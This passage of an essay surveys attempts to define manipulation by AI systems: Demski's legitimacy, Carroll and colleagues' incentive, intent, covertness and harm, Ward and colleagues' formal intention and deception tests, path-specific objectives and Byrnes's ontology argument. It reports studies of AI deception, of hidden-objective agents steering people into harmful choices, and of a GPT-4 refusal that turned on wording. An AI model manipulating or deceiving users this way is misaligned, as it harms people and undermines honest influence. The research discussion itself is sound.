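P₁(x | P₂(x) ∈ [a, b]) ∈ [a, b],

where P₁ is the first person's probability and P₂ is the second's. For example, if she learned that a forecaster put the chance of rain between 70 and 80 per cent, her own estimate would move into that range. The reflection principle says that she should treat her future self like this forecaster. A similar formula with expected values covers opinions about how good something is, which is how the idea extends from beliefs to wants.

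The principle implies that a person's present opinion should equal the average of the opinions she expects to have later. Suppose the woman in the invented example knows that the AI's stories will raise her concern for animals from 0.25 to 0.60. If she fully trusted that change, she should already be at 0.60, so staying at 0.25 means she does not. But if she thought the stories equally likely to take her to 0.10 or to 0.40, she could stay at 0.25 and still defer to either result, because those average 0.25. The principle therefore gives her a reason to be wary of a conversation if she can predict which way it will push her and does not already accept the conclusion.

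One exception is forgetting. People remember today's lunch better than they will in a year, so they should not defer to their future selves about it. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) handles this by having a person defer to what she expects her future self would believe if that self also had her present evidence. This does not help if she will be drunk, or if somebody is going to make her doubt her own memory, because her future self would then misjudge the evidence. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects the reflection principle and illegitimate otherwise. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, and Demski thinks they object to a manipulative AI for the same reason. By this test, whether an AI may tell someone the stories about pigs depends on whether she would defer to the person she would become.

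But her present trust may be mistaken. A man about to join a cult may happily defer to whatever the cult will teach him. Demski therefore distinguishes endorsement, a person's own estimate of which reasoning to trust, from legitimacy in its full sense, the standard the person is trying to estimate. An AI that maximised only endorsement would probably find cases where people's trust is misplaced.

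A designer therefore needs the standard itself. The essay lists dozens of features that might make reasoning trustworthy, including valid logic, fair treatment of rival hypotheses and not arguing towards a conclusion chosen in advance. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, though he is open to a simple theory. A commenter added that people's ideas of legitimacy can conflict, which might lead them to incompatible conclusions. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative" for what people want from an AI, but he does not consider it a True Name.

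Demski has also suggested training an AI to predict where people's opinions would end up after a slow process of revision that they trust. The AI's own process is faster, but people do not trust it. The AI would learn from people's opinions and how they change over time, so nobody would have to supply the correct answer to every question.

But the AI can influence those opinions too. If it trusts every opinion that people will later express, it has no reason to discount approval that it obtained by manipulating them. Demski proposes training the AI to trust only legitimate feedback, but *Legitimate Deliberation* leaves open, among other questions, what counts as manipulating a human.

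## Defining manipulation by how the influence works

Shame and explanation may leave the daughter with the same wish to stay at school, so a definition that distinguishes them has to look at how her father influenced her, regardless of what she ends up wanting. Looking at the method could also avoid the problem with baselines, though they are hard to avoid entirely.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

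Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that existing notions of manipulation depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on AI systems that manipulate people although nobody designed them to. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet posts, and a system trained to get clicks or approval may get more of them by manipulating people.

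An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Causal diagrams make this fairly exact. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control some quantity X exactly when arrows lead from the AI's decision to X and from there to its reward:

decision → X → reward.

For a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks over many days, X could be the user's tastes, since recommendations affect those tastes, which then affect later clicks. The test requires someone to know the arrows but uses no numbers, so it can't show how strong an incentive is. A system that has an incentive to manipulate may still not do so, because it may be too weak or too poorly trained to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model can copy a manipulative style without ever having been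 rewarded for its effect.

Requiring intent would separate systems that reliably act on such an incentive from those that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. Without this requirement, a definition would be too broad, because many systems try random actions while they learn, and one of those actions might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. But researchers disagree about how to measure intent, and some philosophers think a manipulator need not intend to manipulate. According to Marcia Baron, it is enough to have some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it.

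Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call the influence persuasion if she knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but does not agree. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people whether they noticed the influence, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people understand the system, but a person may not know how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is present, and it is unclear which of these matters.

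Some of the philosophers' examples also count against defining manipulation by covertness alone. The parent who calls out to the children about camping openly pressures the other parent. David hides his motive from Dina when she asks about the party, but he gives her good advice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy, since more covertness produces more manipulation on average, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

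Harm seems the hardest of the four to make exact. On one recent definition, an action harms someone overall if she would on balance have been better off without it. This again requires a baseline, as well as a judgement about what is better for her. Suppose a user's politics would have become more extreme without the recommender. It is not obvious that the recommender should be judged against that outcome, or even what "without the recommender" means. She might have seen random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommendations or nothing at all. Better instruments might one day reveal what a system is planning and what its users know about it, but measurement cannot determine which political opinions are harmful.

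Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence on people as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that orders maths exercises. The program is meant to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless without an incentive to do so. People can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender system to get her to learn more maths.

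Several definitions from 2026 combine these elements in words. *CogManip*, which tests language models for manipulative behaviour over long conversations, requires influence to be strategic and covert, to interfere with or bypass rational deliberation, and to serve goals the manipulator already had. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* requires that the manipulator deliberately circumvent or weaken a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation, which influences a person without her full awareness or understanding, with honest, rational argument that leads her to "authentically endorse" her new beliefs. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an AI manipulates a user if it covertly steers her beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective it hides from her.

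A definition that requires somebody to bypass or weaken the other person's reason would miss the case of James, who argues Jacques out of his faith to inherit his money. The definition based on a hidden objective covers it, as long as James keeps quiet about the inheritance. This makes it the strongest of the four definitions, and experimenters can also test it directly by giving an AI a secret goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. But the definition would probably also cover David's good advice to Dina. And "covertly" is no more exact here than elsewhere, so two people could still disagree about the same conversation.

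### When an AI intends an effect

Of the four elements, intent has the most developed formal definition, given in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were the outcome certain anyway. For example, a woman who waters her plants to make them grow would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Now suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were certain to be paid anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would be just as keen to light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

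In symbols, an agent that takes action a intends outcome O if there is an alternative a′ for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O certain),

where EU is the payoff that the agent expects, given its own beliefs about the world.

In the first of the six test cases, for example, Bob lies to Ahmed about a button. Suppose Bob gains 5 if Ahmed presses it, and lying causes Bob discomfort worth 1. Ahmed will press the button only if he believes the lie. Pressing it will also make Ahmed late for lunch, which Bob does not care about. Lying is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to Bob, and telling the truth is worth 0. To find out what Bob intends, we make one outcome at a time certain and check whether telling the truth becomes worth at least 4.

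| Outcome that is certain even if Bob tells the truth | What telling the truth is then worth to Bob | Does Bob intend this outcome when he lies? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed presses the button | 5 | Yes |
| Ahmed has the false belief | 5 | Yes |
| Ahmed is late for lunch | 0 | No |

Bob intends the false belief only as a means, and the definition includes it because Ahmed would press the button if he had that belief for any other reason.

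A definition of deception follows quickly. Ward and three of the same co-authors had already worked on defining AI deception in 2023, and intention is central to the usual account, which Carroll and colleagues describe as broadly agreed: a deceiver intends to give someone a belief that he himself thinks is false. With the formal definition of intention, this becomes two conditions. Bob deceives Ahmed about a claim if

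1. Bob intentionally causes Ahmed to believe the claim, and
2. Bob believes that the claim is false.

The table shows that the first condition holds, and the second holds because Bob knows in the story what the button does. The conditions are about the belief, not the words, so they also cover deception by true statements. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. If he thinks your flight is safe and intends you to believe otherwise, he is deceiving you, even though everything he says is true.

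People often have several reasons for what they do, and the simple test can then fail. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 6. She values helping people at 5, looking good to her friends at 4 and the tax deduction at 3, so the gift is worth 12 − 6 = 6 to her. If one of these benefits were certain anyway, keeping her money would be worth at most 5, so she would still give, and by the test she intends none of them. If any two were certain, keeping the money would be worth at least 7, so she would keep it. Ward and colleagues therefore say that she intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that passes the test, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't value, because it belongs to no such set. By the same reasoning, a salesman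 who recommends a product partly because it suits the customer and partly for the commission may well intend both results.

Ward and colleagues also have a version for cases where nobody knows the agent's payoffs. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long, yellow fruit. When the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a great choice, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

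The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a user's French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original one only for an agent that makes the best choice under every change the experimenter could make, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

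Intent does not distinguish manipulation from help. In another of their examples, a user likes either comedies or dramas, and a recommender system can show her what she likes or something addictive. She will watch either, and the system gets a reward of 1 whenever she watches. In both cases, the system gets the same reward and intends her to watch.

However, Ward and colleagues' example also includes a person who isn't tempted by addictive material. She would still watch what she likes, but not the addictive material. This suggests that the missing part could be a test of whether an influence would still work on someone without a particular weakness. The test is exact once "weakness" is defined, but people may disagree about the definition. For example, it is not clear whether Jacques's need for God was a weakness.

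### Removing the reason to change what people want

A designer could try to build an AI that does not intend to change what people want. It would give them relevant information without aiming at any particular result. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do damage. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a designer to write down a ranking of them at all. The AI is then to ignore any benefit that it would get by changing the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part and ā is some default action, the AI chooses the action a that maximises

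U(a, Z_ā),

which is the reward that a would bring if Z developed as it would have done under ā. The effects of a through every other path still count, which is why they call this a path-specific objective.

Suppose a recommender system can show a user item A or item B. Item A earns 1.0 today and leaves her tastes alone, so that tomorrow also earns 1.0. Item B earns only 0.8 today, but it shifts her tastes so that tomorrow earns 1.5. An ordinary optimiser compares

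A: 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and B: 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3,

and shows her B. With tomorrow's tastes held at their baseline, the comparison is

A: 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and B: 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8,

so the system shows her A.

The exact baseline doesn't affect this choice. If her tastes would have changed for other reasons, and tomorrow would have earned 1.3, both totals rise by 0.3 and A still has the higher total. This is an advantage over definitions that measure how far a person has moved from a baseline. But the baseline would matter if the system could also spend money today on a series that only people with certain tastes will want to watch tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a default policy that people trust, forecasting how tastes usually develop, or assuming that tastes stay the same.

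The method removes an AI's incentive to influence the delicate part, but does not make the AI protect it from change. In one simulation, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long one 1, but a man is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as though he will stay where he is whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. But if he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender system with this objective would have no reason to change users' tastes, but would adjust if they changed. Users usually want that, but the system would also show conspiracy theories to a man whom somebody else had persuaded to believe them.

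Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users of ten types, who became more interested in whatever kind of article they saw. Compared with ordinary training, all three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in users' preferences and kept accuracy about the same. None stopped the drift, and even recommending articles at random caused some.

In the worked example, if B earned 1.2 today, the path-specific system would choose it by 2.2 to 2.0, and the user's tastes would still shift as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they also consider that the articles a user finds most interesting might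 be the ones that would radicalise him, and they regard proving stability as an open problem. A capable AI that talks to someone every day might well be a stronger influence than the ones people have withstood so far.

Somebody also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision, and then observe it, which is hard for something like a belief. When the AI acts over several steps, no real-world experiment can measure the quantity it is meant to maximise, because that quantity combines the effects of one action with the tastes that would have followed from another. A simulation can provide the quantity, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation's model of people.

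The idea is still clear and exact as a definition. An AI uses a person's wants as a means to an end if it would have acted differently had those wants been held at their baseline. The ordinary recommender does this when it chooses B. The chemistry teacher who plans his lessons to turn a pupil into a chemist does it too, which suggests that the definition includes influence people don't object to.

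### The explainer objection

Byrnes considers the same general idea in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and sees much in its favor. It fits the everyday feeling that a person's choice should come from her own will, not someone else's. But he rejects it because of cases like the tutor who tries one explanation after another until the student sees an unwelcome truth.

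Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover true things, especially about the dangers of AI, and explain them to people. An AI that did not care what people believed afterwards would explain things badly. He wants it to behave like "a disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to set them straight, which means optimising for a change in what they believe. But beliefs and wants are closely connected, so an AI that aims to change what people believe will often change what they want too. For example, someone who learns that a plan is dangerous will usually stop wanting to carry it out.

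One commenter on the post replied that the AI could optimise for people's understanding but not for their conclusions. If it found strong arguments that another AI was misaligned, it would make sure people fully understood them. If a bias then led them to dismiss the arguments, it would not try to counteract the bias. As a path-specific objective, this would reward the AI for the listener's understanding while holding her conclusion, and whatever she wants as a result, at the baseline.

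Ward and colleagues' test checks whether an AI works like this. The tester tells the AI that the listener understands everything and still disagrees. If the AI stops, it was aiming at her understanding, but if it looks for new ways to persuade her, it was aiming at her agreement. James would fail this test because he needs Jacques to agree, however well Jacques understands the arguments. An honest tutor with the same arguments could pass. Few other definitions distinguish James from the tutor without mentioning the harm.

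Unfortunately, understanding an argument can't always be separated from agreeing with it. If a student says that she follows every step of a valid proof but rejects the result, her teacher will reasonably conclude that she has missed something. An AI that was sure of a weaker argument could treat every disagreement as confusion, much as believers in a conspiracy theory do, and keep explaining until people gave in. The AI must also choose which of many true things to explain. If it is indifferent to what people conclude, it has no reason to choose unfairly, but its choice may still determine their conclusion. This again raises the question of whether people's opinions are stable under influence that nobody intends.

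Another commenter on Byrnes's post would forbid AIs to optimise for influencing beliefs except in certain permitted ways. AIs could answer people's questions if they did so short-sightedly, without planning for what people would do with the answers. For example, an AI helping a company write its model spec, the document that sets out how its AIs should behave, could explain the relevant considerations but should not present them in a way calculated to lead to a particular spec. If the AI worried that the usual reading of a rule would have bad results, it should leave a note saying so, with reasons that people can follow. The commenter accepts that short-sighted help would sometimes be worse, and shares Byrnes's worry that an AI's other goals could erode such rules.

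Short-sightedness removes some of the incentive to manipulate. In the worked example, a system that counted only today's earnings would choose A, because 1.0 is more than 0.8. But it would still choose any item that manipulated the user into clicking today. Carroll and colleagues think this may be part of why angry posts and misleading headlines spread on social media. Many platforms seem to be considering systems that optimise for longer-term measures, originally in part to reduce clickbait, but a longer horizon gives the systems time to change people gradually. A company can also create long-term pressure by repeatedly retraining short-sighted systems and keeping whichever version is most profitable.

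Openness helps with hidden aims, but it would not have helped the parent who didn't want to go camping. The commenter's rules are still useful because someone else can check whether an AI followed them. The distinction between understanding and agreement comes closer to a definition, and it fits the example of the tutor better, since a good tutor has to plan ahead.

### Whether the result depends on the listener

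A third proposal from the discussion is that the result depends more on who is listening when an AI counsels people than when it manipulates them. Suppose an AI wants a future full of pink ponies and manipulates people to get it. It will adapt its arguments to each person so that everyone ends up in favour of ponies, and an observer can predict this without knowing anything about them. If the AI gives counsel instead, the observer has to know what a person is like to predict her decision. This agrees with Murray and Lombrozo's explanation of their results, that a death the tourist is determined to bring about depends less on the particular businessman.

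The commenter said that "depends" still needed a definition. Mutual information is one candidate. Let V be what a listener values beforehand and C what she decides, and measure I(V; C) over many listeners. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of listener, each suited to a different career. A recruiter who talks all of them into joining the army scores 0 bits, because C never varies. A careers adviser who helps each of them find the right career scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The measure can also distinguish a chemistry teacher who turns every pupil into a chemist from one who succeeds only with those who enjoy the subject.

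The measure can't be the whole definition, however. An AI that tells people a shop is closed will get nearly all of them to stay at home, whatever they value. The commenter expected that good advice would sometimes lead intelligent people to the same conclusion. A spiteful adviser who found the worst career for each listener would also score 2 bits. And an AI could let people lean towards either pink ponies or magenta mermaids, then manipulate them the rest of the way, so that the result depended on them a little. The measure would be most useful as a warning sign in questions of value, where we would expect people to reach different answers.

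### Limiting an AI's overall impact

Designers could stop trying to classify conversations and instead penalise an AI for changing the world too much, for example with

score = reward − λ × (difference between the world with the AI's action and the world without it),

where λ again sets the strength of the penalty. Changing what a person wants can affect everything she does afterwards, so one might hope that such a penalty would make manipulation too expensive.

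Byrnes objects that good advice changes people's goals too, and that even a plain fact can have a large impact. Suppose an AI correctly tells an engineer that a bridge is about to collapse. She closes it, and thousands of people have to change their journeys. Another AI flatters a man into buying a different brand of tea. The first AI has a far larger impact, but only the second manipulates anyone. The penalty depends on how much changes, not on how the change came about, so it can't distinguish shame from explanation when the results are the same, as they may be for the daughter who stays at school.

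The penalty could even encourage manipulation. Once the engineer knows about the bridge, the AI could reduce the difference it has made by persuading her to leave the bridge open. A path-specific objective, by contrast, gives an AI no reason to change her mind or to keep it from changing. A limit on impact might still reduce the damage from manipulation that nobody detects. But the limit would have to be loose enough to let the AI warn the engineer, and an AI could use the same allowance to manipulate her.

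## Checking whether the concepts survive a more accurate picture of people

Every definition so far describes people in terms of wants, beliefs and decisions. Suppose a designer trains an AI on one of these definitions and finds that it works. As the AI keeps learning, it may eventually predict people much better than she can, using concepts she has never heard of. Her definition would then have to apply to people as the AI understands them.

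### When a goal has no clear place in a better model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem in general. A planning AI uses a model of the world to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its goal may refer to states or objects in that model. If it replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. This is an ontological crisis, and the AI has to resolve it before it can plan again. People can go through something similar. The LessWrong encyclopaedia entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Aims that depended on that faith may suddenly seem obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to work out again what to want.

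The history of heat provides a simple case. Imagine a robot that has only the early, undivided concept of heat. Its owner asks it to keep whichever has more heat, a kettle with 1 kg of water at 80 °C or a tub with 100 kg at 40 °C. Then the robot learns modern physics. The obvious repair is to translate each state s of the new model into the old terms and score it as before:

U_new(s) = U_old(f(s)),

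where U_old is the original goal and f is the translation. But there are two reasonable translations. If "heat" means temperature, the robot should keep the kettle. If it means the heat that the water gives up as it cools to a room temperature of 20 °C, the kettle has about 251 kilojoules and the tub about 8,380, so the robot should keep the tub. The old goal does not determine which translation is right. The owner can decide, though, by saying whether she wants to make tea or warm the room.

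Writers on the subject tend to choose cases like this one. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that in the usual examples it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Other cases are harder. For example, someone who believes in one vote per person may not know what to want if a voter can make a thousand copies of himself.

According to *Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012), people in practice seldom translate their goals. They keep their old ontology and goals, and add rules of thumb for using physics in limited circumstances. Dai thought this rather clever, because it lets people use physics without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. One reader commented that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Another asked whether any human had ever successfully come through an ontological crisis, and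 was told that the answer depends on how success is defined.

### Byrnes's argument from accurate modelling

An AI might do as people do, and go on using the everyday concept of manipulation without worrying about its faults. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers this suggestion and rejects it. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. A capable AI will eventually have true beliefs, and concepts that closely match the world as it is.
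2. What the AI wants depends on which of those concepts seem good or bad to it.
3. A person's decisions, and even her deepest desires, result from her biology, her situation and her surroundings, and somebody could change all of these.
4. So the better the AI can model her, the less sense it makes to say that she made a decision and her circumstances did not.
5. The everyday concept of manipulation needs that contrast, because it concerns whether a decision came from her own will.
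6. Therefore, as the AI improves, a desire not to manipulate her will have less and less influence on what it does.

Byrnes compares the AI to someone writing code for a screen display or balancing a pile of rocks. That person has no notion of letting the rocks fulfil themselves. She can avoid thinking about what her actions will lead to, but that isn't the same as letting the rocks fulfil themselves. Byrnes suspects that increasingly competent AIs will see people the same way, as systems that are driven by circumstances and respond predictably to interventions.

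He also considers a hopeful comparison. When he walks at night, the moon seems to follow him, which implies that his visual sense of the world puts it at the wrong distance. He could plan flights to the moon at NASA all day and still see it follow him home. The error would do no harm because he would plan the flights with diagrams and equations, not with his visual impression. An AI that dealt with people like this would plan with its accurate model of them, but the everyday concept of manipulation would remain in another part of its mind and would not affect the plans.

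He also compares the AI to skilled influencers who give their own methods a flattering name. An AI might want to follow social norms, avoid manipulating people and have more paperclips. It could then gradually shift the norms in favour of paperclips, while describing each step to itself as helpful advice.

The influencer example is weaker evidence for step 4 than the moon example. Influencers have no detailed model of anyone's brain, and they still have the concept of manipulation, since most of them would recognise it at once if a rival used the same methods on their mother. They call their own methods something more flattering because it suits them. This shows that people stretch the concept when tempted, which is a serious problem for a designer, but not that the concept stops making sense to someone who understands people well.

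### Choices that have causes

Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes, roughly as long as it comes from the person's own reasons in the right way. A commenter on Byrnes's post used it to argue that explaining someone's choice need not undermine their agency. The commenter says Bob manipulates Ahmed if he gets Ahmed to act against Ahmed's wishes and in favour of Bob's. This is true whatever wishes are made of, even if they are brain states that somebody can describe mathematically.

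Byrnes partly agrees. The commenter quoted an earlier passage in which he wrote that when someone makes a decision, physics predicts that she will think the matter over, weigh her goals and whims, and then choose. If physics is deterministic, the determinism therefore works through her deliberation rather than bypassing it. The commenter called this a reinvention of compatibilism, and Byrnes answered that he had never meant to present it as original. But he maintains that most people's idea of wanting also includes the absence of any cause. It seems to him that there is no answer to whether the everyday concept is "really" a poor version of the exact one or a different concept that resembles it. He mentions that Dennett defended compatibilism in a 1984 book, then wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have recommended giving up the term "free will" altogether.

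The everyday concept of agency includes being unpredictable and choosing according to what one wants, and a more accurate picture of people threatens the first part but not the second. For example, Anna is about to choose between tea and coffee. A stranger thinks either is equally likely, so his uncertainty is 1 bit. A friend knows that she chooses coffee nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.47 bits. An AI with a perfect model of her has no uncertainty. If Anna's agency were her unpredictability, it would shrink from 1 bit to 0 as the observer improved. But all three observers can agree that she will have coffee because she wants it, and that she would have had tea if she had wanted tea. The perfect model confirms this dependence, and the AI can use it to describe how the dependence works more precisely than the friend can.

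So step 4 is right about the impression that a choice has no causes, but not about the dependence of actions on wants. Quillien and German found that this dependence is central to people's judgements about intention.

Compatibilism helps less with how a person came to have her wants. The woman brainwashed into wanting paperclips acts on her own wants from then on, so by the commenter's account nobody is manipulating her any more. Some compatibilists add that her wants must have a suitable history. But she could not have chosen all the influences that formed her, so they have to specify which influences are suitable, and the definitions of manipulation failed to settle that question.

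The same commenter objected that nobody has shown people to be deterministic, and that real unpredictability is scientifically respectable. This is true, but unpredictable people can still be manipulated. Suppose chance events in a man's brain give him a 20 per cent probability of joining a cult, and a recruiter's tricks raise it to 80. His decision is still unpredictable, and the recruiter has still manipulated him. The commenter also thought that the everyday concepts have no practical drawback while people know little about how one another's minds work. The commenter left the possibility of knowing more for the future, which is the situation Byrnes is worried about.

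### What a perfect predictor can still calculate

Another commenter was less persuaded by the complaint about faulty ontology. One can in principle describe any agent by its lower-level mechanics, but the commenter said this is "just like all of physics basically". Complex systems have properties that aren't visible in their parts, and the concepts of belief, intention and preference are worth keeping for the same reason the concept of pressure is. Some people have a mystical and incoherent idea of an agent, but the commenter thought this has no bearing on whether a more coherent version has an exact definition.

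Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" defends a similar position, roughly that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail, even if nobody has noticed it. In an earlier example, he imagined Martians who predict a stockbroker's order for shares by calculating the movements of all the particles involved. Their predictions would be perfect, but if they did only this, they would miss that the order is a real pattern. The stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless other movements of his fingers or lips, and the market would have reacted in the same way.

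Temperature, like density in the balloon example from the discussion of *Vingean Agency*, is unnecessary for an observer who can predict every molecule. But she can still work it out whenever she likes from the average energy of motion, K, of the molecules in a simple gas:

T = 2K / (3k),

where k is a constant of nature. If she wants the room to stay at 20 °C, her detailed knowledge causes no crisis. It makes her better at getting what she wants.

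The argument from accurate modelling has a gap here. The AI may stop needing a concept for its predictions and still have it as a goal, provided that the goal has a definition the AI can apply to its new model. Step 6 would not follow if somebody had such a definition of manipulation. Without one, the AI will have learned only a rough impression from examples, and nothing determines how that impression carries over to a more detailed picture of people. The argument therefore shows why the lack of an exact definition would matter more as AIs improve, but not that no such definition exists.

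This is consistent with Byrnes's position, since he did not offer his account of everyday intuitions as a proof. The commenter who made the comparison with physics acknowledged that people mix up their beliefs, intentions and preferences and are easy to change, and did not quite know what to do about that.

### Attempts to rescue the everyday ontology

Yudkowsky uses "rescuing" a goal to mean keeping it through an ontological crisis by finding the nearest thing to it in the better model. A commenter on Byrnes's post claimed that much of the everyday ontology can be rescued this way with a little work, and that corrigibility is useful and coherent afterwards. The commenter gave the example of the concept of "wanting", which can be rescued using control theory. There, a system controls for a quantity if it pushes that quantity towards a target. This description remains true whatever caused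 the system to behave that way.

The thermostat example shows how much of these concepts survives. Someone who wants the thermostat to turn on the heating can open a window, hold an ice cube against the sensor, or turn up the dial. In human terms, she has changed its circumstances, deceived it, or changed what it wants. An observer who knows the position of every atom in the thermostat can still tell these apart. Another commenter proposed a rule for people based on similar distinctions. Under this rule, honesty is enough when an AI affects someone's predictions, but the AI should get explicit consent before it changes her preferences. The commenter would probably agree to a change that made salads more enjoyable than burgers, but would want the AI to ask first.

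Byrnes accepts that exact concepts of optimisation capture much of what people mean by wanting. But a thermostat's dial, which sets its goal, is separate from its sensor, while people's goals interact with the information they take in. For example, a true story about pigs informs someone and may also change what they want. In addition, a thermostat's dial can be set wrongly only by the standard of its owner's wishes, and people have no owner to provide such a standard.

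One commenter offered a more ambitious defense of the everyday concepts, based on evolution. The commenter proposed that when people trace an action back to someone's will, they are assigning credit for a successful attempt to increase one's own evolutionary fitness, and identifying at whose expense it succeeded. Free will then means that nobody impedes a person's attempts to increase their fitness, and the commenter considers the everyday ontology "rather precise" for this purpose. This may well explain why people developed the concept. As a goal for an AI, though, it gives the wrong answer about a couple who have decided not to have children. An AI that kept trying to change their minds until they had six would have removed an obstacle to their fitness, but they would be right to say that it had manipulated them.

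Byrnes describes how part of the concept of responsibility could survive. The ways people blame one another overlap with a system of punishments that gives everyone better incentives, and game theory can justify such a system without assuming that anyone has an uncaused will. An AI with a perfect model of a thief could still see that fining him deters others. But game theory usually takes people's final goals as given, so it doesn't show which ways of changing those goals are good.

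### Concepts for observers with limited knowledge

Demski defends agency differently, because he does not expect it to survive a perfect observer. In his comment on Byrnes's post, he says that agents in the Vingean sense vanish in the limit of unlimited thinking. A novice who does not know what a grandmaster will play still knows that he would want to copy the move if he were trying to win an identical game. Someone who could work out the best move himself would have no reason to copy it.

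Another commenter thought that this suits the conditions in which people evolved. Asking what something wants helps a great deal in predicting people and animals. It doesn't help with weather or running water, which are also hard to predict, and rocks and plants are easy to predict anyway. So the everyday concept is a good way to recognise other animals quickly, and the commenter expected it to raise some false alarms, since missing a predator is worse than fleeing from a bush.

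It is unclear whether a concept made for observers who know less than the people around them can guide an AI that knows more. All real observers have limits, so an AI will never stop seeing agents entirely, but it may come close with a particular person. If it can predict nearly everything she would say in a conversation about shutting it down, it sees her roughly as Demski sees the ants in his house, since he knows how they find the food.

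The AI might still need the concept of an open choice for itself. As the philosopher Isaac Levi put it, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Someone deciding what to do has to treat several actions as possible, and cannot also take it as settled which one she will choose. An AI that plans would therefore keep something like this concept however much it knew about people, but it would not need to apply it to them.

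Demski's standard of legitimacy avoids this problem because it depends on which changes of opinion people would defer to, not on how much the AI knows. But an AI that predicts people well may be able to gain their trust by means they would reject if they understood them.

### Wentworth's argument that an exact concept must exist

The replies so far try to save the everyday concept. Wentworth, in another comment on Byrnes's post, argues that an exact concept probably exists whether or not the everyday one is any good. He assumes that general intelligence works, or at least can work, by dividing problems into smaller ones, and he invites readers to dispute this. A natural design would be a general problem-solver that passes each part of a problem to another copy of itself.

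Now suppose one copy is working on goal A and another on goal B. The first could often do better by overwriting the second's goal, so that both worked on A. If copies did this all the time, the system could never carry out a complicated plan. With invented figures, if a plan has 20 parts and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing its goal to a neighbour, the chance that all of them survive is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

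So a general intelligence of this kind needs a way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth expects that people can build strong AI and that it will somehow solve this problem. More speculatively, he guesses that different designs would arrive at the same natural solution, and that human minds may already use it. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't specify the solution, but it is the best argument he knows.

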